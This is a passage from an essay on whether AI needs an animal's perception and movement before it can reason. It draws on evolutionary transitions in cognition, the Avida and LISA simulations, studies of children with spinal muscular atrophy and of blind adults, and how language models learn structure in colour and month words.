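Narayanan also thinks Moravec was wrong to call reasoning easy. The early reasoning programs worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules, whereas reasoning about law or medicine takes common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines. He speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the abilities animal brains developed first. His view is close to the necessity version of the cat argument, although he criticises the paradox that others use to support it.

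In January 2026 Narayanan described AI reasoning that could replace human experts in open-ended fields, including scientific research, as "still very much unsolved". The mathematical proofs that followed that year make this hard to defend for research as a whole. He could answer that mathematics is like chess because a computer can check the result. But a chess program chooses from a short list of legal moves, while someone trying to prove a famous conjecture has to work out which ideas to use.

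His other explanation for the limits of AI reasoning fits these results better. AI may struggle with legal arguments because no one can mark millions of them quickly and accurately, and with medicine because medical knowledge is incomplete. As Narayanan says, these limits would have nothing to do with biology. This would also explain why AI improved so quickly in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, while still doing badly at things a cat can do.

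## Whether later abilities depend on earlier ones

How long an ability took to evolve is a poor guide to how hard it is to build, but the order in which abilities evolved might still be informative. Zador and colleagues hold that reasoning works only because the older abilities to perceive and move support it. If this is true of every possible mind, engineers will have to build those abilities first.

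However, one ability can follow another for at least four reasons. One is that the later ability may use the earlier one as a component. In *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, Nejad Kourki (2025) points out that hormones can coordinate an animal's body only if something, usually blood in larger animals, carries them around it. An engineer building a hormone system would face the same requirement.

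Or evolution may have had no other path to the later ability. Masons support a stone arch with a wooden frame until the last stone is in place, then remove the frame. The finished arch stands without it, and a builder with better equipment might not need a frame at all.

The earlier ability may also have created a need for the later one. As animals began to hunt one another, they had to react faster, and Nejad Kourki suggests that this favoured more centralised nervous systems. An engineer can build a fast, centralised system without this evolutionary pressure.

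Finally, the order in which abilities evolved may be due to chance. Our ancestors had hair long before they had language, but nobody thinks language depends on hair.

The necessity version of the cat argument works only if perception and movement are components of general intelligence. If they were just the way evolution reached it, or the reason animals needed it, the argument would hold for animals but engineers could learn very little from it.

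### Stepping stones in evolving programs

Biologists can rarely rerun evolution to find out why one ability followed another, but computer scientists can do something similar with programs. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes experiments with Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for the energy to run. Each program is a string of instructions drawn from a list of 26. The first program in each experiment was 50 instructions long and could only copy itself.

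In an experiment with evolving computer programs, a program earned extra energy by performing any of nine logical operations, and harder operations earned more. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks the positions where they agree. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In all 23, programs had already evolved several easier operations. The parent of the first program to perform EQU could typically perform seven of the eight easier operations. When the researchers rewarded only the hardest operations, populations never evolved them, according to Science Spot.

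Some of the easier operations had to evolve before EQU could, but Lenski and colleagues found that no particular one was essential. Each was missing from at least one of the 23 parents. They also ran 360 more populations in which one or two of the easier operations earned no reward, and EQU still evolved in 124 of them.

The researchers themselves wrote a program that performs EQU in 19 instructions, without first writing programs for the easier operations and gradually altering them. They did need "nand", the only logical instruction on the list, because any program for EQU has to use it at least five times. Nand is therefore a component of EQU, while the easier operations were steps by which EQU evolved.

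We can't learn from Avida whether a cat's abilities to see and move are more like nand or more like the easier operations. But Avida shows that the same history can contain both kinds of dependency, and that we have to look at how an ability works to tell them apart.

### Five kinds of nervous system

In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) try to work out which steps in the evolution of minds depended on earlier ones. They think previous lists of major steps gave too much weight to abilities that people find impressive, such as language. They look instead at control flow, the way information travels through a nervous system from the senses to the muscles. They propose five major transitions, each of which produced a new kind of control flow.

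| Kind of nervous system | Example | How information flows | Learning it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydra, jellyfish | Through a net of neurons with no brain, mostly between nearby sensors and muscles | Growing used to a stimulus or more sensitive to it, and simple associations |
| Centralised | Flatworms, nematodes | From the senses to a brain, and from there to the body, mainly in one direction | Combining several senses, generalising, and taking context into account |
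| Recurrent | Insects | In loops, so that the result of one step can affect earlier steps | Linking events separated in time, and learning simple abstract relations |
| Laminated | Vertebrates, octopuses | Through many looping subsystems that work in parallel and influence one another | Refining skills through practice, and predicting the results of actions over short and long periods |
| Reflective | Humans | Along routes that the brain can itself represent and change | Learning how best to approach a task, and learning through language and culture |

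A loop keeps information active after the stimulus has gone. In a one-way system, a signal passes through each stage once and is lost unless it changes the connections. An insect's brain can keep a signal going round, which gives the insect a working memory and lets it connect a smell with something that happens a little later. The brain can also send a copy of a movement command back to the senses, so that the insect doesn't mistake its own turning for movement in the world.

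In a laminated brain, several such loops can work on the same information at once. When a mammal learns a movement, for example, one set of loops selects the goal and another refines the action. With practice, control of the movement partly shifts from the cortex to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain.

Barron and colleagues call these transitions "cumulative but not progressive". Each builds on the ones before, as when loops add power to a nervous system that already has a centre, but the later kinds of nervous system are not better overall. A nematode can survive damage that would cripple an animal with a more complex nervous system, and a honeybee can find its way around after a few short flights. A small animal that lives for only a few weeks would gain little from a more flexible brain and would need more food to support it.

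### What can evolve and what can exist

These transitions concern evolvability, meaning what a lineage can evolve next given its existing structure. Barron and colleagues suggest that a transition may at first have given an animal no new abilities. A brain with loops can reuse the same neurons, while a one-way brain would need extra layers and the energy to run them. Loops could therefore have spread because they saved energy, with descendants using them only later for working memory and for learning about sequences.

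If this is right, the order reflects which changes were within reach of a particular kind of animal, not which kinds of mind could exist. Barron and colleagues note that a one-way network can make up for its lack of loops with more layers and processors. These additions would be far too great a burden for a worm, but a company with a data centre might accept them.

Their last transition is to "reflection", a term they borrow from computer science, where it means a program's ability to read and change its own instructions. Ordinary computers have been able to do this for decades, although programmers rarely use it. Having this feature doesn't give a computer a human's powers of thought, so the example is limited, but it does show that a feature which came last in animals can exist in a machine that went through none of the earlier stages.

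Nejad Kourki adds a stage before the first transition, in which ordinary cells coordinated an animal's movements before any cells had specialised as neurons. Placozoans, which are tiny animals with no neurons, still move this way. He argues that a specialised network could not have evolved without this earlier stage. This seems plausible for animals, but people built artificial neural networks without going through that stage.

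All of this history is partly speculative, because brains don't fossilise. Barron and colleagues say they are offering accounts of how the transitions could have happened. They propose that the brain's structure changed first and better learning followed, whereas Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka think that selection for better learning drove the changes in the brain. Saberi (2025) compares the two proposals in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?* and thinks both processes probably played a part. To the extent that Ginsburg and Jablonka are right, some of the order of the transitions reflects what animals needed to learn to survive, and an engineer's machine may have no such needs.

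### Towers of learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka also divide the history into five stages, but they define each by how animals learn. In the first, animals with simple nerve nets grow used to a stimulus or become more sensitive to it. In the second, animals with a central nervous system learn to associate simple stimuli with responses. The third stage is "unlimited" associative learning, in which an animal can learn about combinations of sights, sounds and actions, even when there is a delay between a stimulus and what follows it. The fourth stage is imagination, and the fifth is symbols and culture.

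The philosopher Daniel Dennett had earlier described a tower of four kinds of creature, each of which finds good behaviour by trial and error in a different way. "Darwinian" creatures adapt only through natural selection, so bad designs die out. "Skinnerian" creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try things during their own lives and repeat what works. "Popperian" creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first test actions in their heads, so they can reject a fatal one without trying it. "Gregorian" creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, use language and other social tools to learn from what others have tried.

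We can also state LeCun's complaint about language models in terms of Dennett's tower. Language models look Gregorian because they draw on the recorded experience of millions of people. But LeCun denies that they have a proper world model with which to test actions in advance, so in his view they are not fully Popperian. If each floor of the tower were a component of the next, no such system could work. If the floors only reflect the order in which animals acquired these abilities, a machine could have abilities from a high floor while lacking some from the floors below.

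### Animals that became clever separately

If two abilities appeared in the same order in lineages that evolved them separately, chance is a poor explanation for that order. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) looks for such "tower-like" patterns, in which one ability must come before another, "or at least always does".

He finds one near the bottom of Dennett's tower. Many animals can learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. Fewer have shown that they can learn from the results of their own actions. In a 2013 review of experiments on invertebrates, every animal known to learn from its own actions could also learn to predict events, while some, such as spiders and wasps, had shown only the ability to predict events. Bees, crabs, some molluscs and vertebrates can all learn from their own actions. These groups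 are only distantly related, so the ability probably evolved several times, each time in animals that could already learn to predict events.

The pattern is uncertain because researchers may have failed to find an ability that some animals have, or may not have looked for it. The two kinds of learning are also hard to separate in practice. A rat that presses a lever for food may have learned that pressing produces food, or that the experience of pressing predicts food. Godfrey-Smith treats the absences as provisional for these reasons. Even a perfect pattern would mainly rule out chance, and we would still have to work out whether the earlier ability was part of the later one, was the only path to it, or created the need for it.

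Octopuses are a better test of more advanced abilities because their ancestors split from ours so early. Barron and colleagues place octopuses in the laminated group with vertebrates, which suggests that brains with many parallel loops evolved at least twice. An animal can evidently be clever without a vertebrate's brain or skeleton.

Crows can solve problems that take several steps, even though their brains have clusters of neurons instead of the layered cortex of mammals. The layers themselves are therefore not essential for this ability, though Barron and colleagues think information probably flows through the clusters in an equivalent way. Crows are weaker evidence than octopuses about whether parallel loops are needed, because birds and mammals probably inherited those loops from a common ancestor.

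Bees are the hardest case to reconcile with the view that abstract abilities come after the abilities of a mammal. Honeybees can learn to choose the item that matches one they have just seen, and bumblebees can respond to how objects are arranged relative to one another. Penn and colleagues might reply that such tasks require only perception. Even so, bees manage them without anything like a cat's brain or body, so if abstract abilities depend on sensorimotor competence, an insect's may be enough.

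However, none of these animals could show that reasoning is possible without perception and movement. An animal that could reason but not find food would starve, so evolution could never have produced one, even if such a mind is possible. Language, as far as we know, evolved only once, so we can't check whether it required the abilities that came before it.

### What engineers can skip

In evolution, every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce in competition with its neighbours, and natural selection can't favour a change because it will be useful a million years later. Engineers don't have this restriction, because a company can pay for a machine that does nothing useful for ten years.

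Engineers can also train a machine on text written by fully developed minds, an advantage no animal lineage had before humans. Someone who writes instructions for changing a tyre learned how by using their eyes and hands, but a reader can learn that the nuts should be loosened before the car is raised without having to discover it. A language model learns from an enormous number of such reports, along with textbooks, arguments and proofs.

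Defenders of the cat argument can reply that such a system's competence comes from animals and that the system doesn't really have it. If they mean that language models would not exist without people who can see and move, they are right, but depending on people for their existence doesn't limit what the models can do, any more than it limits what pocket calculators can do.

The reply could also mean that knowledge borrowed from human writing is incomplete. People leave out what every reader already knows, such as how a full cup feels as it starts to tip. A system that has only the written part may do well on familiar questions but fail when it has to work something out from what was left out. This objection is more serious, and it can be tested because it predicts failures where people have written little and nobody can easily check the answers.

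This argument does not imply that AI will fail everywhere. Where a model's attempts can be checked, as in mathematics, it can learn things from them that nobody has written down. For example, the proofs that AI systems found in 2026 were new. Even if those systems got the foundations of their reasoning from people with bodies, they have built on them.

### Seventeen simulations

A more direct approach is to identify the parts of reasoning and look for them in animals. Hummel and Heaton, who described how a cat assesses an unfamiliar room, propose three main parts.

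They call the most basic one dynamic binding, the ability to group features temporarily. An animal may notice something red, something round, something approaching and something with big teeth. It needs to know whether the red thing is the round one, which may be a berry, and whether the thing with big teeth is the one approaching. The grouping has to be temporary because the same features will combine differently a minute later. In Hummel and Heaton's model, neurons for features that belong together fire at the same moments. Researchers have seen such synchrony in monkeys, cats and insects.

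The next part is representing relations between two or more things, any of which can change. Logicians call this a multi-place predicate. "The lion is larger than the monkey" combines two bindings, lion with larger and monkey with smaller, into one statement. A mind that can do this can also put one statement inside another, as in "Mary knows that the lion is larger than the monkey".

The last part, structure mapping, means matching the elements of one situation to those of another and remembering the matches. In a well-known experiment, people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending troops at it from several directions. This helped them see how a doctor might destroy a tumour with rays from several directions. They had to match the fortress to the tumour and the troops to the rays.

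Hummel and Heaton tested what each ability contributes by removing abilities from LISA, an existing computer model of human reasoning by analogy. All four versions kept dynamic binding. One had no other ability, a second could also represent relations, a third could also map structures, and the fourth could do both. They turned off mapping by preventing the model from learning matches. They removed relations by replacing each one with two separate descriptions, such as "small" and "large" for "smaller than", and kept the features otherwise the same.

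Each version was then tested on four tasks. In each, the model had a description of what was in front of it and a memory of one similar situation, and had to decide whether something in that memory also applied to the new object.

- It saw a table and a bowl, and remembered a shelf that it could walk on. It had to work out that it could walk on the table.
- It saw a small toy and a large box, and remembered that a mouse, being smaller than a breadbox, could go on top of it. It had to infer that the toy could go on the box.
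- It saw a stick with the same shape as one that had once been useful for getting termites out of a mound, but with the colour of a useless one. It had to judge that the new stick would work.
- It saw an unfamiliar coffee maker with the water tank above the filter instead of beside it. It had to work out where to pour the water.

In the last three tasks, the researchers chose the features so that relying on resemblance alone would give the wrong answer. The toy, for example, had more in common with a remembered fork that could not go on top of anything. A version passed if the neurons for the right object fired together with those for the right conclusion.

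| Task | Binding only | Binding and relations | Binding and mapping | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on a table | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Putting a toy on a box | Failed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Choosing a stick | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Using a new coffee maker | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |

In the seventeenth simulation, the version with binding only tried the toy and the box again. This time it had the relation "smaller than" in its memory but still could not perceive it, and it also failed. Hummel and Heaton based this version on Balint's syndrome, in which brain damage leaves people unable to see more than one object at a time. They predict that people with the syndrome will be unable to judge whether one unfamiliar object can be stacked on another.

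The pattern is neat partly because Hummel and Heaton designed each task to require particular abilities and wrote the features by hand. The simulations are therefore better evidence about what the tasks require than about what real animals can do. The most informative result is that neither relations nor mapping could make up for the lack of the other, even when the version with mapping was given a second look at the toy and the box.

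### Why a cat may need only binding

Walking on a table also involves a relation, between the table and the cat. But the cat only has to judge whether it can walk there itself, so its brain can treat "can be walked on" as a property of the table. The same applies to a mouse's distance from the cat's paw. The brain needs a separate set of neurons for each body part, but there are few body parts. This shortcut doesn't work for the toy and the box, because neither side of that relation is always the same.

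Hummel and Heaton also tentatively suggest that bumblebees, and rats that learn about causes, may have some ability to represent relations without mapping. Chimpanzees that use tools may be able to map without representing relations. If so, neither ability depends on the other, and bees and chimpanzees can't be ranked on a single scale in this respect. Human reasoning may have taken so long to appear because both abilities had to evolve in the same species.

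On this theory, reasoning has an older ability as a component, which supports the idea that later abilities depend on earlier ones. But that component is binding, which even fruit flies seem to have, rather than a cat's ability to climb or hunt. LISA has no body, yet the full version solved the problem with the coffee maker.

A defender of the cat argument could answer that Hummel and Heaton gave LISA a description of the table as large and flat, whereas a cat has to work this out from the light that reaches its eyes. LISA can't process images. Perhaps the hard part of intelligence is getting from raw experience to useful descriptions, and the researchers did that part themselves. This is a fair point about LISA, and it again raises the question of whether a machine can get good enough descriptions from text, where people have already turned their experience into words.

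### Other ways to bind

Language models may have a different way to bind. They use a network design called a transformer, which recalculates for every new passage how much each word should influence the others. Hummel and Heaton accept that this could resemble dynamic binding or substitute for it, but they doubt that it is as flexible, because the calculation depends on the network's training data. They expect it to fail on unusual combinations.

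As evidence, Hummel and Heaton asked three AI systems in 2025 for a picture of a tent on the wing of a plane that was parked on the wing of a seagull. The systems drew creatures that were half plane and half bird, or put things on the wrong wing. People have no trouble imagining the scene. Hummel and Heaton expect developers to fix any particular example by training on it, but think errors of this kind will persist.

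The pictures are weak evidence about reasoning, since a system could understand the request and still draw the picture badly. Mathematics is a harder test of binding. Someone who proves a new theorem has to keep track of which property belongs to which object through a long, new argument, and a single mix-up can ruin it. AI systems have proved open conjectures, which they could hardly have done if they could handle only familiar combinations. They seem to have acquired some equivalent of binding, at least in mathematics, without an animal's history.

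Language models may have learned binding very inefficiently. Hummel and Heaton point out that a language model trains on more text than a person could read in thousands of years, while children can learn a word from two or three examples. We would expect a difference like this if animals are born with good machinery for binding and a network has to approximate it from data. In that case, engineers could reach the same ability by another route, but they might learn from fruit flies how to use less data and energy.

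### Minds that evolution never produced

A mind may be possible even in a region that is empty on the maps drawn by Solé and colleagues. Evolution reaches only a small share of the workable designs, partly because organisms must limit their energy use and selection favours whatever suits the local environment.

One of their maps places systems by how much they compute, how much they interact and how much agency they have. Artificial systems cluster where computation is high and agency is low. Solé and colleagues define agency by how much a system's own choices matter to its survival. Let *V* be how far the system is from breaking down at a given moment, and let π be its policy, meaning the way it chooses actions. Its expected viability over a period *T* is

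*J*(π) = E[∫₀ᵀ *V* d*t*],

and its agency is |∂*J*/∂π|, or how much *J* changes when the policy changes. A cat that stops hunting may starve, so its agency is high. People can pause, copy or restart a language model whatever it does, and they also choose its goals, so its agency is low.

This is a difference between cats and language models, but it is partly a difference in their circumstances. A mathematician on life support, whose survival depended entirely on other people, would have little agency in this sense but could still prove theorems. Low agency may matter a great deal for a robot that has to look after itself, but nothing in the definition suggests that it would prevent abstract thought.

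We can't tell from the maps which empty regions engineers will be able to reach. Solé and colleagues place systems on them by rough comparison rather than exact measurement. But at least one region has filled up recently. On their map of how people and machines interact, the area for machines with complex abilities and rich conversation was almost empty until language models arrived.

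## Whether children need movement and sight before language and thought

Unlike an animal in the wild, a child who can't move survives, because other people feed and carry them. Psychologists can therefore study children with severe paralysis, and children born blind, to find out whether a person can acquire language and abstract thought without first being able to move around or see.

### Piaget's stages

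Jean Piaget, whose stages of object permanence psychologists later used to test cats, thought that action had to come before language and thought. He divided childhood into four periods, and *Reflections on Piaget* (Piattelli Palmarini, 2019) gives the ages for each.

| Period | Age | What the child learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Birth to 2 | Act on objects and notice the results |
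| Pre-operational | 2 to 6 or 7 | Use words and images to stand for absent things |
| Concrete operations | 6 or 7 to 11 or 12 | Reason logically about real objects |
| Formal operations | 11 or 12 onwards | Reason about abstractions and hypothetical cases |

Piaget held that each period of a child's development is necessary for the next. He thought that children inherit only a general way of building intelligence, and that they build it by acting on objects and organising those actions.

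In October 1975 Piaget debated the linguist Noam Chomsky, who thinks people inherit a specific faculty for grammar. Zlatev (1999), in *sensorimotor experience and language*, quotes an exchange from the debate about how to test the two views. The biologist Jacques Monod suggested that if language grows out of sensorimotor experience, a child born paraplegic should have great difficulty learning it. Chomsky predicted that even extreme disabilities would have at most a marginal effect. Nobody there knew of any systematic evidence.

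Monod's example was not quite right, because Piaget's theory predicts trouble for a child who can't act on objects at all, and a child with paralysed legs can still play with toys. Some of Piaget's defenders replied that even a child who couldn't act on objects could still move their eyes, and that this would be enough. Segalowitz (1980) argued in *Piaget's Achilles' Heel* that eye movements are not "secondary circular reactions", Piaget's term for actions that babies repeat because of their effect on something outside them, such as shaking a rattle. If eye movements did count, hardly any child could be used to test the theory.

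In the same debate, Piaget's colleague Bärbel Inhelder made the weaker claim that only some properties of language come from sensorimotor experience. It predicts particular gaps in a paralysed child's language, rather than the much more general failure that Piaget's claim predicts.

### The kitten carousel

The most famous evidence that movement matters comes from cats. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and placed them in pairs in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness. The other rode on a platform that moved whenever the first kitten did, so both saw much the same things. The researchers then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a glass-topped table that looks solid on one side and seems to have a steep drop on the other. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reports that the walkers could tell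 the two sides apart, but the riders showed no sign of doing so.

Held and Hein concluded that animals need to move themselves to develop normal visual skills. In a later experiment, each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. It passed the tests with the eye it had used while walking but failed with the other, so a general reluctance to move was not why the kittens that only rode had failed in the earlier experiment.

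*Where Is the Action in Perception?* points out that the riders may have seen the drop perfectly well but not learned to connect what they saw with how to move their legs. They could also partly catch up. When Held and Hein let former riders walk around in the light, the kittens did learn to stretch out their paws towards an approaching surface, though they took longer than usual.

Other researchers found the result hard to replicate, and one team suspected that the kittens that rode had just been bored. The team gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a small cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to recognise the drop without walking, while kittens given similar light but less to interest them did not. Walking may therefore have helped mainly by giving the kittens a reason to pay attention.

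### Learning to crawl

Babies can see depth months before they become wary of heights. New crawlers will go over the edge of a bed, but most become cautious within two to four weeks. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) attributes this change to how babies learn to balance. When we move forwards, our surroundings stream past at the edges of our vision, and crawling babies learn to use this movement to keep steady. At a drop there is little nearby to stream past, so they feel unstable.

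Campos's group tested this with babies who could not yet crawl, choosing some at random to drive a small motorised cart with a joystick. The drivers later responded more strongly than the others when the side walls of a room moved, and their hearts sped up more when an experimenter lowered them towards the deep side of a visual cliff. Because the researchers chose the drivers at random, driving very likely caused these differences.

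Crawling also seems to help babies find hidden objects. In Piaget's "A-not-B" task, babies watch someone move a toy to a new hiding place, but younger babies often keep searching the old one. After a three-second delay, 76% of eight-and-a-half-month-olds who had been crawling or using a baby walker for at least nine weeks searched correctly, compared with 13% of those who had never moved around by themselves.

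Babies who dragged themselves along on their bellies did no better than those who couldn't crawl. Anderson and colleagues suggest that belly crawling takes so much effort that the babies have little attention left for their surroundings. As with the kittens, moving may matter because of what it leads a baby to notice.

The comparison of hidden-object searches was not randomised, so early crawlers may have been ahead in other ways. But a study of seven babies with spina bifida, a condition that delays crawling, supports a causal link. The babies started to crawl at 8.5 to 13.5 months, and their success at a simpler search task rose from 14% of trials before they crawled to 64% afterwards.

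The effects may not last. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière (2014), in *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition*, review a study in which the age at which children began to move around did not predict their spatial memory at four and six, although how much they explored did. Another study, however, found that people who had started moving early had better visual and spatial memory well into adulthood. Anderson and colleagues accept that children can develop the same abilities in other ways, since some babies show signs of wariness before they can crawl.

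### Children who never crawl

Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells in the spinal cord that control muscles. Children with type 2 can sit and usually have some use of their hands, but they never learn to crawl or walk unless treatment helps them.

Harry Sieratzki and Bencie Woll used a standard checklist of early language to study ten children with spinal muscular atrophy, aged 18 to 35 months, who could not stand or walk. Woll (1999) reports in *motor impairment and language* that the children had average vocabularies, though the youngest knew slightly fewer words because they lacked some words about moving around. Their grammar was unusually advanced. Eight of the ten were at or above the 75th percentile for word forms, and six were above the 90th percentile for applying rules too widely, as when a child says "goed" instead of "went". A child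 who makes this mistake has worked out the usual rule for the past tense.

Sieratzki and Woll suggest that these children study language while other toddlers are busy with the physical world. If so, Monod was wrong to expect great difficulty, and Chomsky was wrong to expect almost no connection between movement and language. Inhelder's weaker claim would predict a small gap like the children's missing words for moving around.

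James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer tested spatial thinking in children with type 2 SMA who had never crawled, walked or driven a powered wheelchair. The table compares them with healthy children of the same age, using results from Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière's review.

| Test | Children with SMA | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an object under one of several cups after the tray turned half a circle | 12, aged 21–36 months | No difference |
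| Finding an object that had moved between three places while hidden | 14, aged 20–36 months | Better than healthy children |
| Understanding French words for where things are | 12, aged 24–37 months | No difference |
| Using those words | The same 12 | Better than healthy children, especially with "in front of" and "behind" |

The second test is similar to the ones most cats fail. These toddlers were much less mobile than a cat, so following an object through hidden moves evidently doesn't require a cat's agility.

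The result with the turning tray is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test may have missed the ability that crawling improves. In an earlier study of 33-week-old babies, crawlers found the object more often than non-crawlers (72% versus 25%) when the experimenter carried them to the other side of the table. When the experimenter turned the table instead, crawling made no difference.

Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière offer two explanations for why the children with SMA did so well. The children may pay closer attention to their surroundings, and they may learn about space by asking adults to move things for them. A child who says "behind the box" and watches someone reach there acts on the world indirectly. These children could also reach for objects themselves, so the results are stronger evidence against a need for crawling than against Piaget's claim about handling objects.

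Children with type 1 SMA, the most severe common form, provide a stricter test. *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children* (Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the records of 22 such children aged 3 to 11, ten of whom had never been able to hold up their heads. An examiner pointed to the possible answers one at a time, and the children signalled yes or no in any way they could, including by moving their eyes or eyebrows. Their median IQ on a test of completing visual patterns was 120, and the ten most severely affected children did as well as the rest. Thirteen of the children also took a test of understanding grammar, and their median score was in the normal range.

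The clinic had seen 74 patients with type 1, but the study left out those who had no reliable way to signal yes or no or who were medically unstable, so the average for all children with the disease could be much lower. But if acting on objects were strictly necessary for thought, even a few children who could think well without it would be hard to explain. Piaget's defenders would have to say that the most severely affected children had moved enough, or that eye movements count as action.

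Recent studies of children with type 1 SMA have found more mixed results. *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (Gnazzo, Pisanò et al., 2026) reviewed 23 studies of SMA and found that intelligence was mostly normal in the milder types but ranged from above average to severely impaired in type 1. Language problems were common. In one study of 16 children with various types, the average IQ was 102, but 73% had a spoken language disorder.

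Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, tested 32 toddlers who had received treatment for type 1 and found that 14 scored below the normal range for cognition. Children with better hand skills tended to score higher on cognition (a correlation of 0.65) and language (0.75). Overall strength and movement did not predict cognition. This seems to support Piaget, who emphasised handling objects.

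Some children with SMA may do poorly for other reasons, though. Many tests for toddlers require them to handle things, so a child with weak hands may score badly even if their thinking is unimpaired. The protein that people with SMA lack also has a role in the brain, so the disease may harm both hand control and thought. Neither reason could explain why other children with SMA do well.

### What blind people know about appearance

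Blind children can crawl and handle toys, so Piaget's theory gives less reason to expect them to have trouble. The philosopher John Locke made a stronger prediction in the 17th century, arguing that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He thought someone blind from birth might learn to call marigolds yellow but believe that "yellow" described their texture.

In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl called Kelli. When they told her to look up, she reached up, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back. For her, "look" meant exploring with her hands. By the age of four, she knew that only physical objects have colours and that people can perceive colours only with their eyes.

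Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, measured how much blind adults know about what animals look like. They tested 20 people blind from birth, 20 sighted people in the laboratory and 35 sighted people online. In one task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture or colour. The correlation between the blind and sighted groups' sorting was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour. Only the sighted people made piles of white, pink or black animals.

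Blind and sighted people also differed in their knowledge of size. When participants ranked animals from smallest to largest, sighted people in the laboratory agreed with the online group's ranking 81% of the time, compared with 50% for blind people. For height, the figures were 62% and 30%. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports, for example, that both groups knew elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

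Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mainly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. If you know that a robin is a bird, you can work out that it has feathers and wings, but not what colour it is. Blind and sighted people disagreed most about colour, even though sighted people found it by far the easiest of the three features to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people tell them, you would expect the two groups to agree well about colour.

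Blind people do understand how colour works. In a later study by the same laboratory, blind and sighted adults heard descriptions of invented objects, such as a spiky green gem, and judged how likely another object of the same kind was to be the same colour. Their judgements were identical, according to The Brighter Side's *Blind people can’t see color but understand it the same way*. Locke was wrong about blind people's understanding of colour, but they miss many particular facts that sighted people pick up at a glance.

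Blind people learn to talk and reason as sighted people do, which weakens LeCun's argument from the amount of data that a four-year-old has taken in through the eyes. Vision may still be a convenient way for a machine to learn about the world, but human-level language and reasoning don't require it.

### Experience that remains

All of these people had some bodily experience. The children with SMA could see, hear and feel other people carrying them, and the blind participants could walk around and touch things. People also find substitutes for abilities they lack. *Cognitive development in the absence of object manipulation during infancy* (Kopp and Shaperman, 1973) describes a boy born without limbs who batted and rolled objects with his head and trunk. Richard Boydell, who was quadriplegic and could not speak, learned to write excellent English on a special typewriter. Some people cited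 him as evidence that language does not depend on movement, but *sensorimotor experience and language* (MacWhinney, 1999) notes that he seems to have had good use of his feet.

The brain can also adapt to the loss of a sense. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision responds to language, which may give them extra capacity for understanding difficult sentences. Losing a sense is therefore unlike removing one part of a machine and leaving the rest unchanged.

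The evidence counts strongly against the idea that every child must crawl, or see, before they can talk and reason, and somewhat less strongly against the idea that every child must handle objects first. It doesn't show whether a mind could develop with no bodily experience at all, because every child has had some. The evidence is also compatible with LeCun's view that intelligence needs a world model, since a paralysed child can build one by watching and a blind child by touching and listening.

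### Growing up and evolving

Biologists have long rejected Ernst Haeckel's 19th-century proposal that a developing embryo passes through the adult forms of its ancestors. But people are still tempted to see a baby's progress from grasping to crawling to talking as a short replay of evolution.

The evolutionary and developmental sequences have different causes. Evolution changed what our ancestors inherited, and each generation had to survive with the abilities it already had. A child inherits the genes for a human brain at conception, then develops abilities as the brain and muscles mature and the child gains experience. The child's parents already have these abilities and can help. As far as we know, our ancestors walked upright for millions of years before anyone spoke, yet many children take their first steps and say their first words within a few months of each other. Some children with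 spinal muscular atrophy learn to talk without ever walking.

A child's brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years in animals that moved and saw, and some of what other animals learn through action may already be built into it. Anthony Zador argues that much of an animal's competence is innate, which would make this more likely. A child who talks without having crawled therefore doesn't show that language could have evolved in a species that never moved.

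This limits what engineers can infer from these children. Like a child, a language model learns from people who already have language, but its network has no such evolutionary history. If paralysed children reason well because evolution gave them a brain already prepared for a world of objects, a machine would have to get that preparation from its design or its training data.

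## What text alone teaches models about colour, sound and touch

A machine could acquire from text some of what evolution built into children's brains, because people's experience of the world affects what they write. Whatever a text-only model knows about colour, noise or texture must have come from words.

A model could learn that orange lies between red and yellow from a textbook, or from the way people use colour words. People disagree about whether a sunset is red or orange, and about whether an egg yolk is orange or yellow, but they rarely hesitate between red and yellow. The word "orange" therefore shares more contexts with "red" and with "yellow" than those two words share with each other. A model can predict text better if its internal numbers for "orange" fall between those for "red" and "yellow".

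How often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that this regularity makes simple word models arrange the months in a circle. They found the same shape in large language models, and it remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. They show that this happens when a hidden factor governs which words occur together. For months, the factor could be the time of year, which also affects how often people write about snow or harvests. Hue could play the same role for colour words.

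### How to compare a model's colours with a person's

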